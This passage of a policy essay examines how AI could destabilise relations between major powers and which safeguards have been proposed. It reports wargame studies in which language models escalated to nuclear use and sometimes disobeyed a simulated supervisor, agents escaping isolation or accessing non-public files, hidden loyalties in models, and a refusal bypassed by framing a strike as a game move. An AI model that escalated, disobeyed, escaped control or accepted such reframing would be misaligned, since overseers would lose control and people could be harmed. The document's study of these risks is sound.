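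Retaliation is also uncertain. Mueller notes that everybody would know who had launched a large missile strike, but whoever was behind a cyberattack, a sabotaged power line or an assassination might stay unknown. B may then be unable to punish the culprit, which makes secret attacks more tempting. B may also blame A for damage that A did not cause.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a country has to act. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait until it is attacked and still retaliate. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the sabotage in MAIM as preventive, so it has to come before the rival succeeds. A government that is unsure how close its rival is to success therefore has a reason to act early.

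Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so it is better to build stable rules around the threat. They say in the paper that they are not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities, just as analysts who described mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. They contrast their proposal with earlier calls to seize a monopoly on superintelligence or to destroy the world's AI chips.

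That is a fair defence of studying the threat, but governments would still need to see what a rival is doing and agree on what would trigger sabotage. The paper also does more than describe the threat, since it suggests ways to build the deterrence regime and says the regime needs careful maintenance. If governments followed this advice before agreeing on a trigger, sabotage could come to seem normal while remaining unpredictable.

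*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea compelling but recommends that the major powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than police AI by threatening one another. Mueller's options for discouraging a preventive attack overlap with these measures. A government can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate so that attacking would do the rival more harm, or reassure the rival so that it expects to lose less by waiting. Each option changes a different number in the example, so a government could combine all three.

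### Haste

Even if neither country wants to attack, both may adopt AI too quickly. Suppose each can test a new AI air-defence system for either two years or six months. If only one hurries, it gains an 18-month lead. If both hurry, neither gains a lead and both have a poorly tested system. Each may still hurry, because falling 18 months behind seems worse than having a poorly tested system.

In a RAND model of the AGI race, each country weighs the advantage it expects from being first against the risks of going faster. The model is about development, but an agency that fears falling behind a foreign counterpart faces much the same choice about adopting AI.

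Brundage says competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and he expects the consequences to grow as AI becomes more capable. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each country has to guess what the other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could shorten that period. Her argument is weaker if speed and openness don't go together, and they may not, because countries in a close race have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

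An accident could lead to war if one side took it for a deliberate attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal. Australia is friendly to the United States, but if the agent had opened files at a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had to work out whether American intelligence had sent it. They might not have believed OpenAI's explanation.

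Rushed adoption may not produce the strength that rivals fear. RAND warns that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem, in which case the value of AI would depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A country whose AI agents keep causing outages could gain less from AI than its rival, even if it spent more.

### Dependence

A government that relies on AI also gives its enemies a target. Suppose a state runs its tax collection, army supplies and military pay on one model in three data centres. An enemy that shut them down could leave units without fuel or ammunition before serious fighting began.

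A temporary weakness in B's AI can give A a reason to attack even if AI has not made B any stronger. Suppose A could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 by disabling B's AI on the first day of a war, but only until B finishes its backup systems next year. If A waits, its chance falls back to 0.5. This is the same drop of 0.3 as in the original example, so A has the same reason to attack now. B might also strike first because it knows how exposed it is.

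Mueller writes that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. He is discussing AI development, but attacks on most of these targets could also disrupt a government's daily use of AI.

Fearon sees one way cyberattacks could discourage war. A commander who can't tell whether the enemy has broken into his systems will be less confident about any complicated operation, including an attack. This makes war slightly less likely if both sides are equally exposed, but cyberattacks favour the attacker if only one side can keep its own systems clean while disabling the other's.

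Government agencies can do more themselves about dependence on AI than about the other dangers, by keeping backups and people who can do the work without it. In early 2026, US civilian offices replaced Claude quickly, but they could turn to other companies' models. Those alternatives would help much less if an enemy had shut down the data centres the companies shared. RAND has proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against enemy forces that use AI, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

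### A state in the hands of a few

If a small group used AI to take over the leading state, the commitment problem would get worse, because other governments would have more reason to doubt that state's promises. Democratic leaders break agreements too, but courts, legislatures and officials can make that harder. A ruler who had removed all of these checks could promise to leave his neighbours alone and then change his mind at any time.

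A rival might also see an opportunity to attack during the coup, while the armed forces were divided about whom to obey. If it expected the new ruler to control a loyal automated army within a year, it might conclude that it had to act at once.

This argument has the least evidence. No foreign power attacked the Soviet Union during the failed coup of August 1991, when it was unclear for three days who would control thousands of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could probably deter a new regime as they did the old one. Countries without nuclear weapons would be in more danger but also the least able to attack first. They might give in instead, and the group could then extend its power abroad without a war.

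### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides left export controls on chips out of the talks.

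Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise agree closely. The governments would discuss risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold the next exchange in November, according to the Chinese statement, or by November, according to the American one.

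In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. But six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

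Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for "strategic stability", according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

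No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent had said before the trip that the two sides would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate November round.

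The incident channel could help most with accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

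A warning helps only if the other side believes it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also call it an accident, so the channel would work better if the sender shared technical records that the receiver could check. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information, and these records would be among their most sensitive.

The dialogue does much less to address fears of a shift in power. Neither country has publicly offered to limit how strong its AI becomes, and Bessent said after the summit that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States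 is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As long as Chinese leaders believe that, they have less reason to expect a lasting loss of power, but that could change if the restrictions worked as Washington intends.

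## Could AI in crisis decisions escalate a conflict between major powers?

In a crisis, a government's leaders may have only hours or minutes to decide whether to use force. AI could summarise the intelligence they read, recommend what they should do, or act by itself under *pre-delegated authority*, which is permission given in advance to act without asking a person at the time.

### How an error could lead to an attack

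Suppose satellites photograph a rival's missile launchers leaving their garages. The crews may be going on an exercise or preparing to fire.

An AI system that summarises intelligence could mislead leaders by leaving something out. Suppose it reads 5,000 reports overnight and gives the president's staff one page. The page describes a rival's launchers but omits a routine notice that the rival's spring exercise starts that week. The staff don't know the notice exists, so they have no reason to ask for it. They still have some hours to find out, though, and an analyst at another agency may have read the notice.

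Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 99% of a rival's real preparations for an attack and 1% of its military exercises, but the rival holds 200 exercises for every real preparation. The system would raise about two false alarms for every true one, so an alarm would be right about a third of the time. A president who had heard that the system was "99% accurate" would probably take an alarm to mean that an attack was almost certain.

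If AI also recommends what to do, the mistake affects which options the president is shown. Because the system is treating an attack as likely, it recommends striking the launchers, dispersing the air force or sending an ultimatum. The president can reject all three, but the list doesn't include calling the rival to ask about the exercise. Somebody has to think of that before time runs out, possibly within minutes.

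With pre-delegated authority, the system acts without an official choosing among options. A system with orders to protect the country's forces might jam communications to a rival's launchers as soon as its estimate of the likelihood of an attack passed a set threshold. The rival's commander would lose contact with his units during an exercise and might conclude that a war had begun. Officials could have prevented this when they chose the threshold months earlier, but once the jamming starts, they can only stop it and try to explain.

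### A cyber exchange in three minutes

In the lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein imagines a cyber exchange in which an AI system acts under this kind of authority. A foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the US East Coast's electrical grid, and an AI system at US Cyber Command responds.

| Time | What happens in the scenario | Does it exist today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3:47 a.m. | The foreign AI probes the grid's control systems | States already probe one another's infrastructure |
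| 30 milliseconds later | The US system detects the probe and gives a 99.7% probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack | Automatic detection exists. A reliable estimate of intent is supposed |
| Less than a second later | The system rules out monitoring, probing back and blocking, and chooses a counterattack under authority it already has | Federal systems automatically block suspicious connections. The authority to counterattack is supposed |
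| 3:50 a.m. | Malware has taken air defences offline, disrupted military communications and destabilised the attacker's power grids | Supposed. It would probably require earlier access to those networks |
| 3:51 a.m. | A Cyber Command officer learns that the operation is over | Supposed. The Army's cyber commander said in October 2026 that all his agents' work had a human in the loop |
| 7:30 a.m. | The president hears about it at breakfast, and leaders in Congress find out later from CNN | Supposed |

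Automatic blocking is much safer than automatic counterattack. Rozenshtein says the federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. That is about 32 a second, too many for people to approve individually. If the system blocks a harmless connection, somebody can restore it. But a system that counterattacked in response to one in every hundred million of those requests would launch at least ten attacks a year.

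The 99.7% figure supports a counterattack less than it seems to, because it is the probability that the probe is reconnaissance, and states often scout networks they never attack. The US system could therefore identify the probe correctly and still start the conflict by counterattacking. It could also be wrong about who sent the probe, since an attacker can work through computers in another country.

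The target makes the scenario more dangerous because air forces try to disable air defences before they bomb, so the foreign government might reasonably expect bombers next. It would have more than three and a half hours to decide how to respond before the US president knew there was a problem. If it had also given an AI system authority to retaliate, the response could come within seconds.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, said at Carnegie Mellon University that the United States and its allies will need to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can. She added that a clash of cyber tools could grow into a full conflict almost by accident. The need for speed is a strong argument for letting AI defend a country's own networks, but a much weaker one for letting it attack someone else's, because a government can usually stop an intrusion first and decide later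 whether to retaliate.

### The double black box

After such an exchange, Congress would want to know why the system attacked. Deeks uses the term *double black box* for the two obstacles it would face. The inner box is the AI, whose own designers may be unable to explain why it reached a particular decision. The outer box is the official secrecy around it. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book on the subject, notes that national security agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings.

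The two problems make each other harder to solve. A member of Congress with a security clearance might not understand the system's records, and an independent engineer who could understand them might not have a clearance. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* says this concern doesn't depend on officials being malicious or incompetent, because secrecy can also encourage carelessness and groupthink.

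Secrecy would also make it harder to calm the other country, because the best evidence of a mistake would be technical records that a government wants to withhold. The planned US–China incident channel would face the same problem. Even if the president released the records, they might not show what went wrong.

### What models have done in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to test how language models behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took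 violent or nuclear action. Later tests of 12 newer models gave similar results, and models sometimes disobeyed a simulated supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a fictional US–China conflict without nuclear options. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion between players or asked them directly for a decision. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds didn't make it reproduce the differences between those players.

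The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In 21 games totaling 329 turns, three models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. They could lie in their announcements.

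In 95% of the games, at least one side chose an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The next table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its 14 appearances. A game between two copies of the same model counts as two appearances.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
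| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two simulated accidents) |

Under the rules, an action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

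The figures for limited strikes may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon, because the two steps just below all-out war are worded mainly as threats. The evidence on concessions is clearer, since no model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions.

### Did the rules invite escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation in several ways. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession gave ground to the opponent. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side won outright once it was far enough ahead, so a nuclear strike could end the game before the opponent retaliated. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

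Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the instructions told players that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the winner of a 15-turn race took everything. Unlike the winner of this game, a real leader who launched a successful first strike would still have to fear retaliation from the other side's surviving submarines.

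The rules don't explain everything, though, because models behaved very differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne suggests that training had given it a preference for restraint that pressure could overcome. He accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding.

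In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. The players could describe any move they liked and set their own goals. The analysts expected similar escalation, but the players avoided war, and did so again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

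This suggests that the goal matters a lot, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, unlike Payne's, so they can't say why the results differed. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Models learn from classic works on nuclear strategy, which cover threats and resolve much more than how to back down. To deter rivals, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the internet. This could well be part of the explanation, but the models in League and Dawson's peaceful games would have been trained on the same data.

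### A larger test with fewer nuclear strikes

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 situations, varying which country the model advised and how the prompt described the danger. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

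Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model picking at random would have chosen one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time.

Part of the gap between these results and Payne's 95% comes from what each study counts. The benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98^31). So a model that rarely recommends a strike could still be dangerous in a long crisis if officials consulted it at every step and followed its advice. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, the models, or how each side reacted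 to the other.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes another set of AI simulations, with results that fell between the two. Nuclear weapons were used, but usually to a limited extent, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage.

### Would a model give a president the same advice?

A model may behave differently in a game than when an official asks it for real advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game designed so that launching was always the best move. Game results may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a real strike. The study also shows that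 an official could get around a refusal by calling the question an exercise.

An AI model's advice can change with the language it reasons in, and even when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in Touchent's study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In their own benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officials asking it the same question could get different recommendations, such as a nuclear threat and a diplomatic protest.

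The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Either way, a test with invented countries may be a poor guide to the advice a particular government would get.

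Human advisers can also push for war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites and invade Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade instead. AI should be compared with the advisers a leader would otherwise have. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their questions, so nobody can tell from their results whether the models are more aggressive than generals or diplomats.

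Kennedy also had advisers who disagreed, whereas copies of one model would have the same bias. League and Dawson point out that running a model a thousand times doesn't remove that bias. Repeated runs could still show an official that the model's answer was unstable.

AI could also make war less likely by catching mistakes. In November 1979, US warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked other satellites and radars and found no missiles. An AI system could make such comparisons faster and point out when two sources disagree, but only if it had access to data unaffected by the error. If it relied on the same faulty data, it could appear to confirm the false alarm independently.

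Better predictions of what a rival will do could also prevent a war. Payne's models often predicted well, but they did worse when it mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Officials may come to trust a model that has been right about a rival for months, which makes them more likely to act on a wrong forecast.

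### How armed forces use AI now

Armed forces already use AI for the first of the three roles, but there is less evidence for the other two. Rozenshtein says Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. This makes the work much faster, but leaves far fewer people who might notice that the system has mislabelled a lorry as a missile launcher. Maven began with image recognition, so its record doesn't show how well language models would do.

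The armed forces began using language models more recently. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts, according to Rozenshtein. Press reports describe the department's use of Claude in the Iran war, but it is unclear from them whether anyone asked the model if the United States should attack, or how much its answers influenced commanders. A commander who uses a model to compare plans is getting recommendations from AI, even if a person approves the final order.

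The clearest current examples of AI acting without human approval are defensive, such as blocking suspicious network connections. AI has also flown an F-16 against human pilots in mock dogfights. This shows that AI can make fast combat decisions, but not that any government has authorised it to start a fight.

### The promise on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

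The agreement rules out the simplest disaster, a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, but it covers only the final decision. A president could keep full control of the launch order while AI detected the supposed attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and wrote the list of responses. If the missiles were 15 minutes away, the president would have little chance to check any of it.

The promise also doesn't cover conventional or cyber operations that could lead to nuclear war. In Rozenshtein's scenario, an AI system attacks another country's military command networks. If those networks also served the country's nuclear forces, its leaders might fear they were about to lose the ability to retaliate. The United States would still have kept its promise, because no AI had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

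After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a broader understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation. That might cover a counterattack like the one in the scenario, but only if both governments counted a three-minute cyber operation as major.

Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says there is no way to verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. It would be easier to check whether a system can launch a weapon without a person's approval, though this would require access to some of a country's most secret equipment. Even then, inspectors wouldn't learn what the person giving approval had read beforehand, or which reports an AI system had left out.

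## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons covers a single decision, while other proposals cover the everyday work of government. Most of these proposals restrain some of the people and groups who could gain power from AI more than others. For example, a model that refuses unlawful orders could stop a president from misusing it, but the company that trained it could still give it a secret loyalty. It also matters who can remove a safeguard, because a leader who wants to misuse AI will start by removing the ones he controls.

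### Slower adoption

An agency that adopts AI slowly and keeps its officials can still refuse an order, change its supplier or switch off a faulty AI agent. Slow adoption therefore restrains leaders, developers and AI systems. But an administration can easily abandon this safeguard, because it can buy AI and leave posts vacant without a new law.

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that governments also face dangers if they wait to adopt AI. AI may create problems faster than officials can understand them, companies that use it may act in ways that regulators can't follow, and a state without it could become too weak to govern.

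This gap can widen even if the government stays the same length of time behind. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every six months, and a regulator always uses AI that is a year older than the AI used by the companies it oversees. When the companies' AI can do one-hour tasks, the regulator's can do 15-minute ones. Two years later, the companies' AI can do 16-hour tasks and the regulator's can do 4-hour ones.

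Uneven adoption of AI could also shift power within the government. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts in April 2025, according to Vaintrob. An agency that can handle more work may take on more responsibility, so if only civilian agencies are cautious about AI, the armed forces could become more powerful than those who oversee them.

Vaintrob also worries that a government that delays adopting AI will do so in a rush after a crisis. Agencies would then have less time to test the AI and train their staff. There might be fewer suppliers by then, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. The AI would also be more capable, and so more dangerous to use untested.

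The Pentagon's GenAI.mil gained 1.7 million users in about nine months, which suggests that fast adoption doesn't require a crisis. Starting early doesn't guarantee that agencies will be careful later, and Vaintrob accepts that steady adoption could make officials want more automation than they can safely manage. Much depends on what an agency does with the time AI saves. An agency that hires engineers and keeps its claims officers learns to supervise AI, while one that cuts staff mostly becomes dependent on it.

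Vaintrob doesn't want the government to adopt AI faster everywhere, and points out that nobody controls the pace of adoption across all agencies. The essay recommends measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff. It also suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could quickly join agencies if there were a rush to adopt AI. Safeguards should be easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones when they are short of staff, especially in a crisis. The Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" gave much the same reason.

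### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even on the orders of the people they work for. This design is meant to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employers and willing to break the law for them. Legislators could make it a condition of using AI agents in government.

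Law-following AI mainly restrains leaders, because it would refuse some of the illegal orders that officials used to refuse. If the training worked, it would also stop a misaligned system from pursuing its aims by illegal means. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the limit. A statute would forbid a president to order this, but it wouldn't physically prevent the change if his own staff held the model and knew how to retrain it.

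O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, describes another limit of his earlier proposal. A law-following AI system could still use loopholes, because using them is legal by definition. The law always has gaps, and a capable system will be good at finding them. A president with broad emergency powers might do a great deal of harm without giving such a system an unlawful order.

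Officials and courts also disagree about what the law requires. Suppose a president tells an AI system to stop paying grants to cities that oppose him. His lawyers say this is legal, a trial judge says it isn't, and the appeal will take a year. The system needs to know whose view to follow, and there are three main options:

- **The executive's lawyers.** The system could follow the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The president could then get his way by appointing a lawyer who agreed with him. In Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter already list the growing use of this office's opinions to shield dubious actions among the pressures on US institutions.
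- **The courts.** The system could obey the judge until a higher court overruled her. This would protect the cities, but only once somebody had sued, and most orders never reach a judge.
- **The system's own judgement.** It could predict what the courts would decide. This would work before anyone sued, but the prediction would depend on the system's training, so a company's engineers would influence what the government may do.

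A reasonable compromise would be for the AI system to obey court orders, refuse anything clearly unlawful and send doubtful cases to a named official responsible for the decision. This arrangement would probably stop an order to falsify election results. It would be much less effective against an order based on a weak but arguable legal theory, and a leader who removes checks on his power one at a time can rely on many such orders.

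Even obeying the courts can be complicated. After the two rulings on Anthropic, a law-following AI purchasing agent at the Pentagon would have had to ignore Hegseth's designation of the company under one statute but enforce its exclusion under another.

### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe's response to the problem of loopholes is to have Congress approve individual AI systems for the functions most open to abuse. It would work as follows:

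1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", where misuse would threaten the constitutional order and be hard to remedy afterwards. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. A statute bans AI from these functions unless Congress has authorised it. Congress exempts testing and some lower-risk systems, such as narrow AI built for one kind of task.
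3. The president proposes a particular system. His report describes its models, test results, safeguards and users, and the changes an agency could make later.
4. Congress negotiates the details and passes an ordinary law that approves the system. The law can include an expiry date, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks a condition.
5. Officials who wilfully use AI without approval face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who wilfully help them.

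O'Keefe compares this safeguard to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vote on every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited harm. If a single AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. Hearings could also examine how the system behaves in situations the rules don't cover, since that behavior would be hard to define in a statute.

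He gives the example of a system that combines data from several agencies with purchased records and camera footage to identify possible crimes, then obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A government could use it to pursue its opponents while ignoring crimes by its friends. Law-following AI might not prevent this, because each case could look lawful on its own, and defendants rarely succeed in proving that prosecutors singled them out.

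The proposal mainly restrains presidents, who could not lift the ban alone. But Congress could repeal it, and a president whose party controlled both chambers might get any system approved. To enact the ban, Congress would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A president who expected the other party to win the next election might be more willing to sign.

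O'Keefe acknowledges that the most compelling objection may be that Congress is too divided and knows too little about AI. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for each party and some shared experts. He also points out that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations.

If Congress can't agree on a rule now, a president can usually go on using AI. Under O'Keefe's ban, AI would stay out of the protected functions until Congress agreed to allow it. This default is the proposal's main strength, but it would also keep out useful systems. A government that couldn't use AI to investigate crimes committed with AI would be in the position Vaintrob fears.

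Enforcement is another weakness. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, who could tell them not to charge officials for using a banned system and could pardon those officials before leaving office. A supplier might be more cautious, because it would have to deal with the next administration too. The ban would also cover few of the ways AI could start a war, since most of O'Keefe's examples concern power at home. An automated counterattack on a foreign military would probably need a separate rule.

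### Checks on the developer

Buying AI from several developers reduces each company's power over a government, but it can also help leaders get around a refusal, as the Pentagon did. The effect depends on whether officials can use any one model or need several to agree.

Suppose two models each refuse an unlawful order 80% of the time, independently. If officials can use whichever model complies, the order succeeds 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If both models must agree, it succeeds 4% of the time (0.2²). Requiring both to agree would also block more lawful orders. If each model wrongly refused 5% of them, nearly 10% would fail.

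These figures hold only if the models fail independently, and models trained on much the same text may not. Unless a statute required two models to agree, an agency head could drop the rule as soon as it became inconvenient.

Audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for developers, or leaders acting through them, to plant such loyalties in a model. In experiments, auditors who could only ask a model questions usually failed to find a hidden loyalty, so auditors would also need access to the model's training data and internals. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the developer can withhold them unless a contract or law requires access. An audit also covers only one version of a model, so each update would need a new audit.

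O'Keefe argues that Congress shouldn't depend on the executive branch's testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He proposes a research office that would have staff with security clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems. The office would still rely heavily on tests by others, so its staff would need to know enough to judge their quality.

Publishing the rules a model is meant to follow lets outsiders check its behaviour against them. Developers already write such rules, often called model specifications or constitutions. According to O'Keefe, they combine firm bans, such as on helping people build weapons of mass destruction, with broader guidance about character. If a company publicly promises that its model won't favour any political leader, a single clear example of favouritism is evidence that something has gone wrong.

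A developer that publishes the rules for its model can still change them, but not quietly. The bigger problem is that the rules describe how the model should behave, and anyone who planted a secret loyalty would leave it out. Agencies may also use a different version of the model, such as Claude Gov, so the published rules would need to explain the differences.

### Permissions that people can withdraw

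Another approach is to give each AI agent only the access it needs and let people withdraw that access at any time. This mainly restrains AI systems, because an agent with less access can do less harm, whatever its aims.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding legal authority to AI agents' technical permissions. Existing software can confirm that an agent had permission to open a file, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. Under this design, an organisation would register each agent and link it to a responsible person or body. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms while the agent worked, and withdrawing the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

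An AI agent could keep acting after losing its legal authority, so an agency needs technical controls as well. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which isolates each agent and can quarantine one that tries to escape. The quarantine runs on separate hardware, which should make it harder for an agent to disable. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July, so an agency would have reason to want both isolation and quarantine.

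The legal design still needs testing. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and evidence from real use as open questions, and participants outside the framework as a limitation. If an agent made an unregistered copy of itself, officials might not know there was a copy to revoke.

Dependence is a more serious objection. Suppose a benefits office has agents that make 10,000 decisions a day and staff who can make 1,000. If a manager suspends the agents for ten working days, the backlog grows to 90,000 claims. Once restarted, the agents can only keep up with new claims, so staff need another 90 working days to clear the old ones. A manager who knows this may leave an agent running even when it is behaving suspiciously. The permission is revocable in practice only if the office has a backup, and Vaintrob recommends keeping qualified staff who can step in when automated systems fail.

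Revocable permissions for AI agents do little to restrain leaders, because whoever grants access can also widen it. They may even make leaders stronger, since a president who can switch off any agent at any time can remove those that refuse his orders and keep those that obey.

### Better AI for courts and legislatures

Congress and the courts could use AI to keep up with an executive branch that has it. In Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees, report abuses on its own or comply with court orders automatically. Vaintrob suggests tools that would identify possible compromises between lawmakers and check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones.

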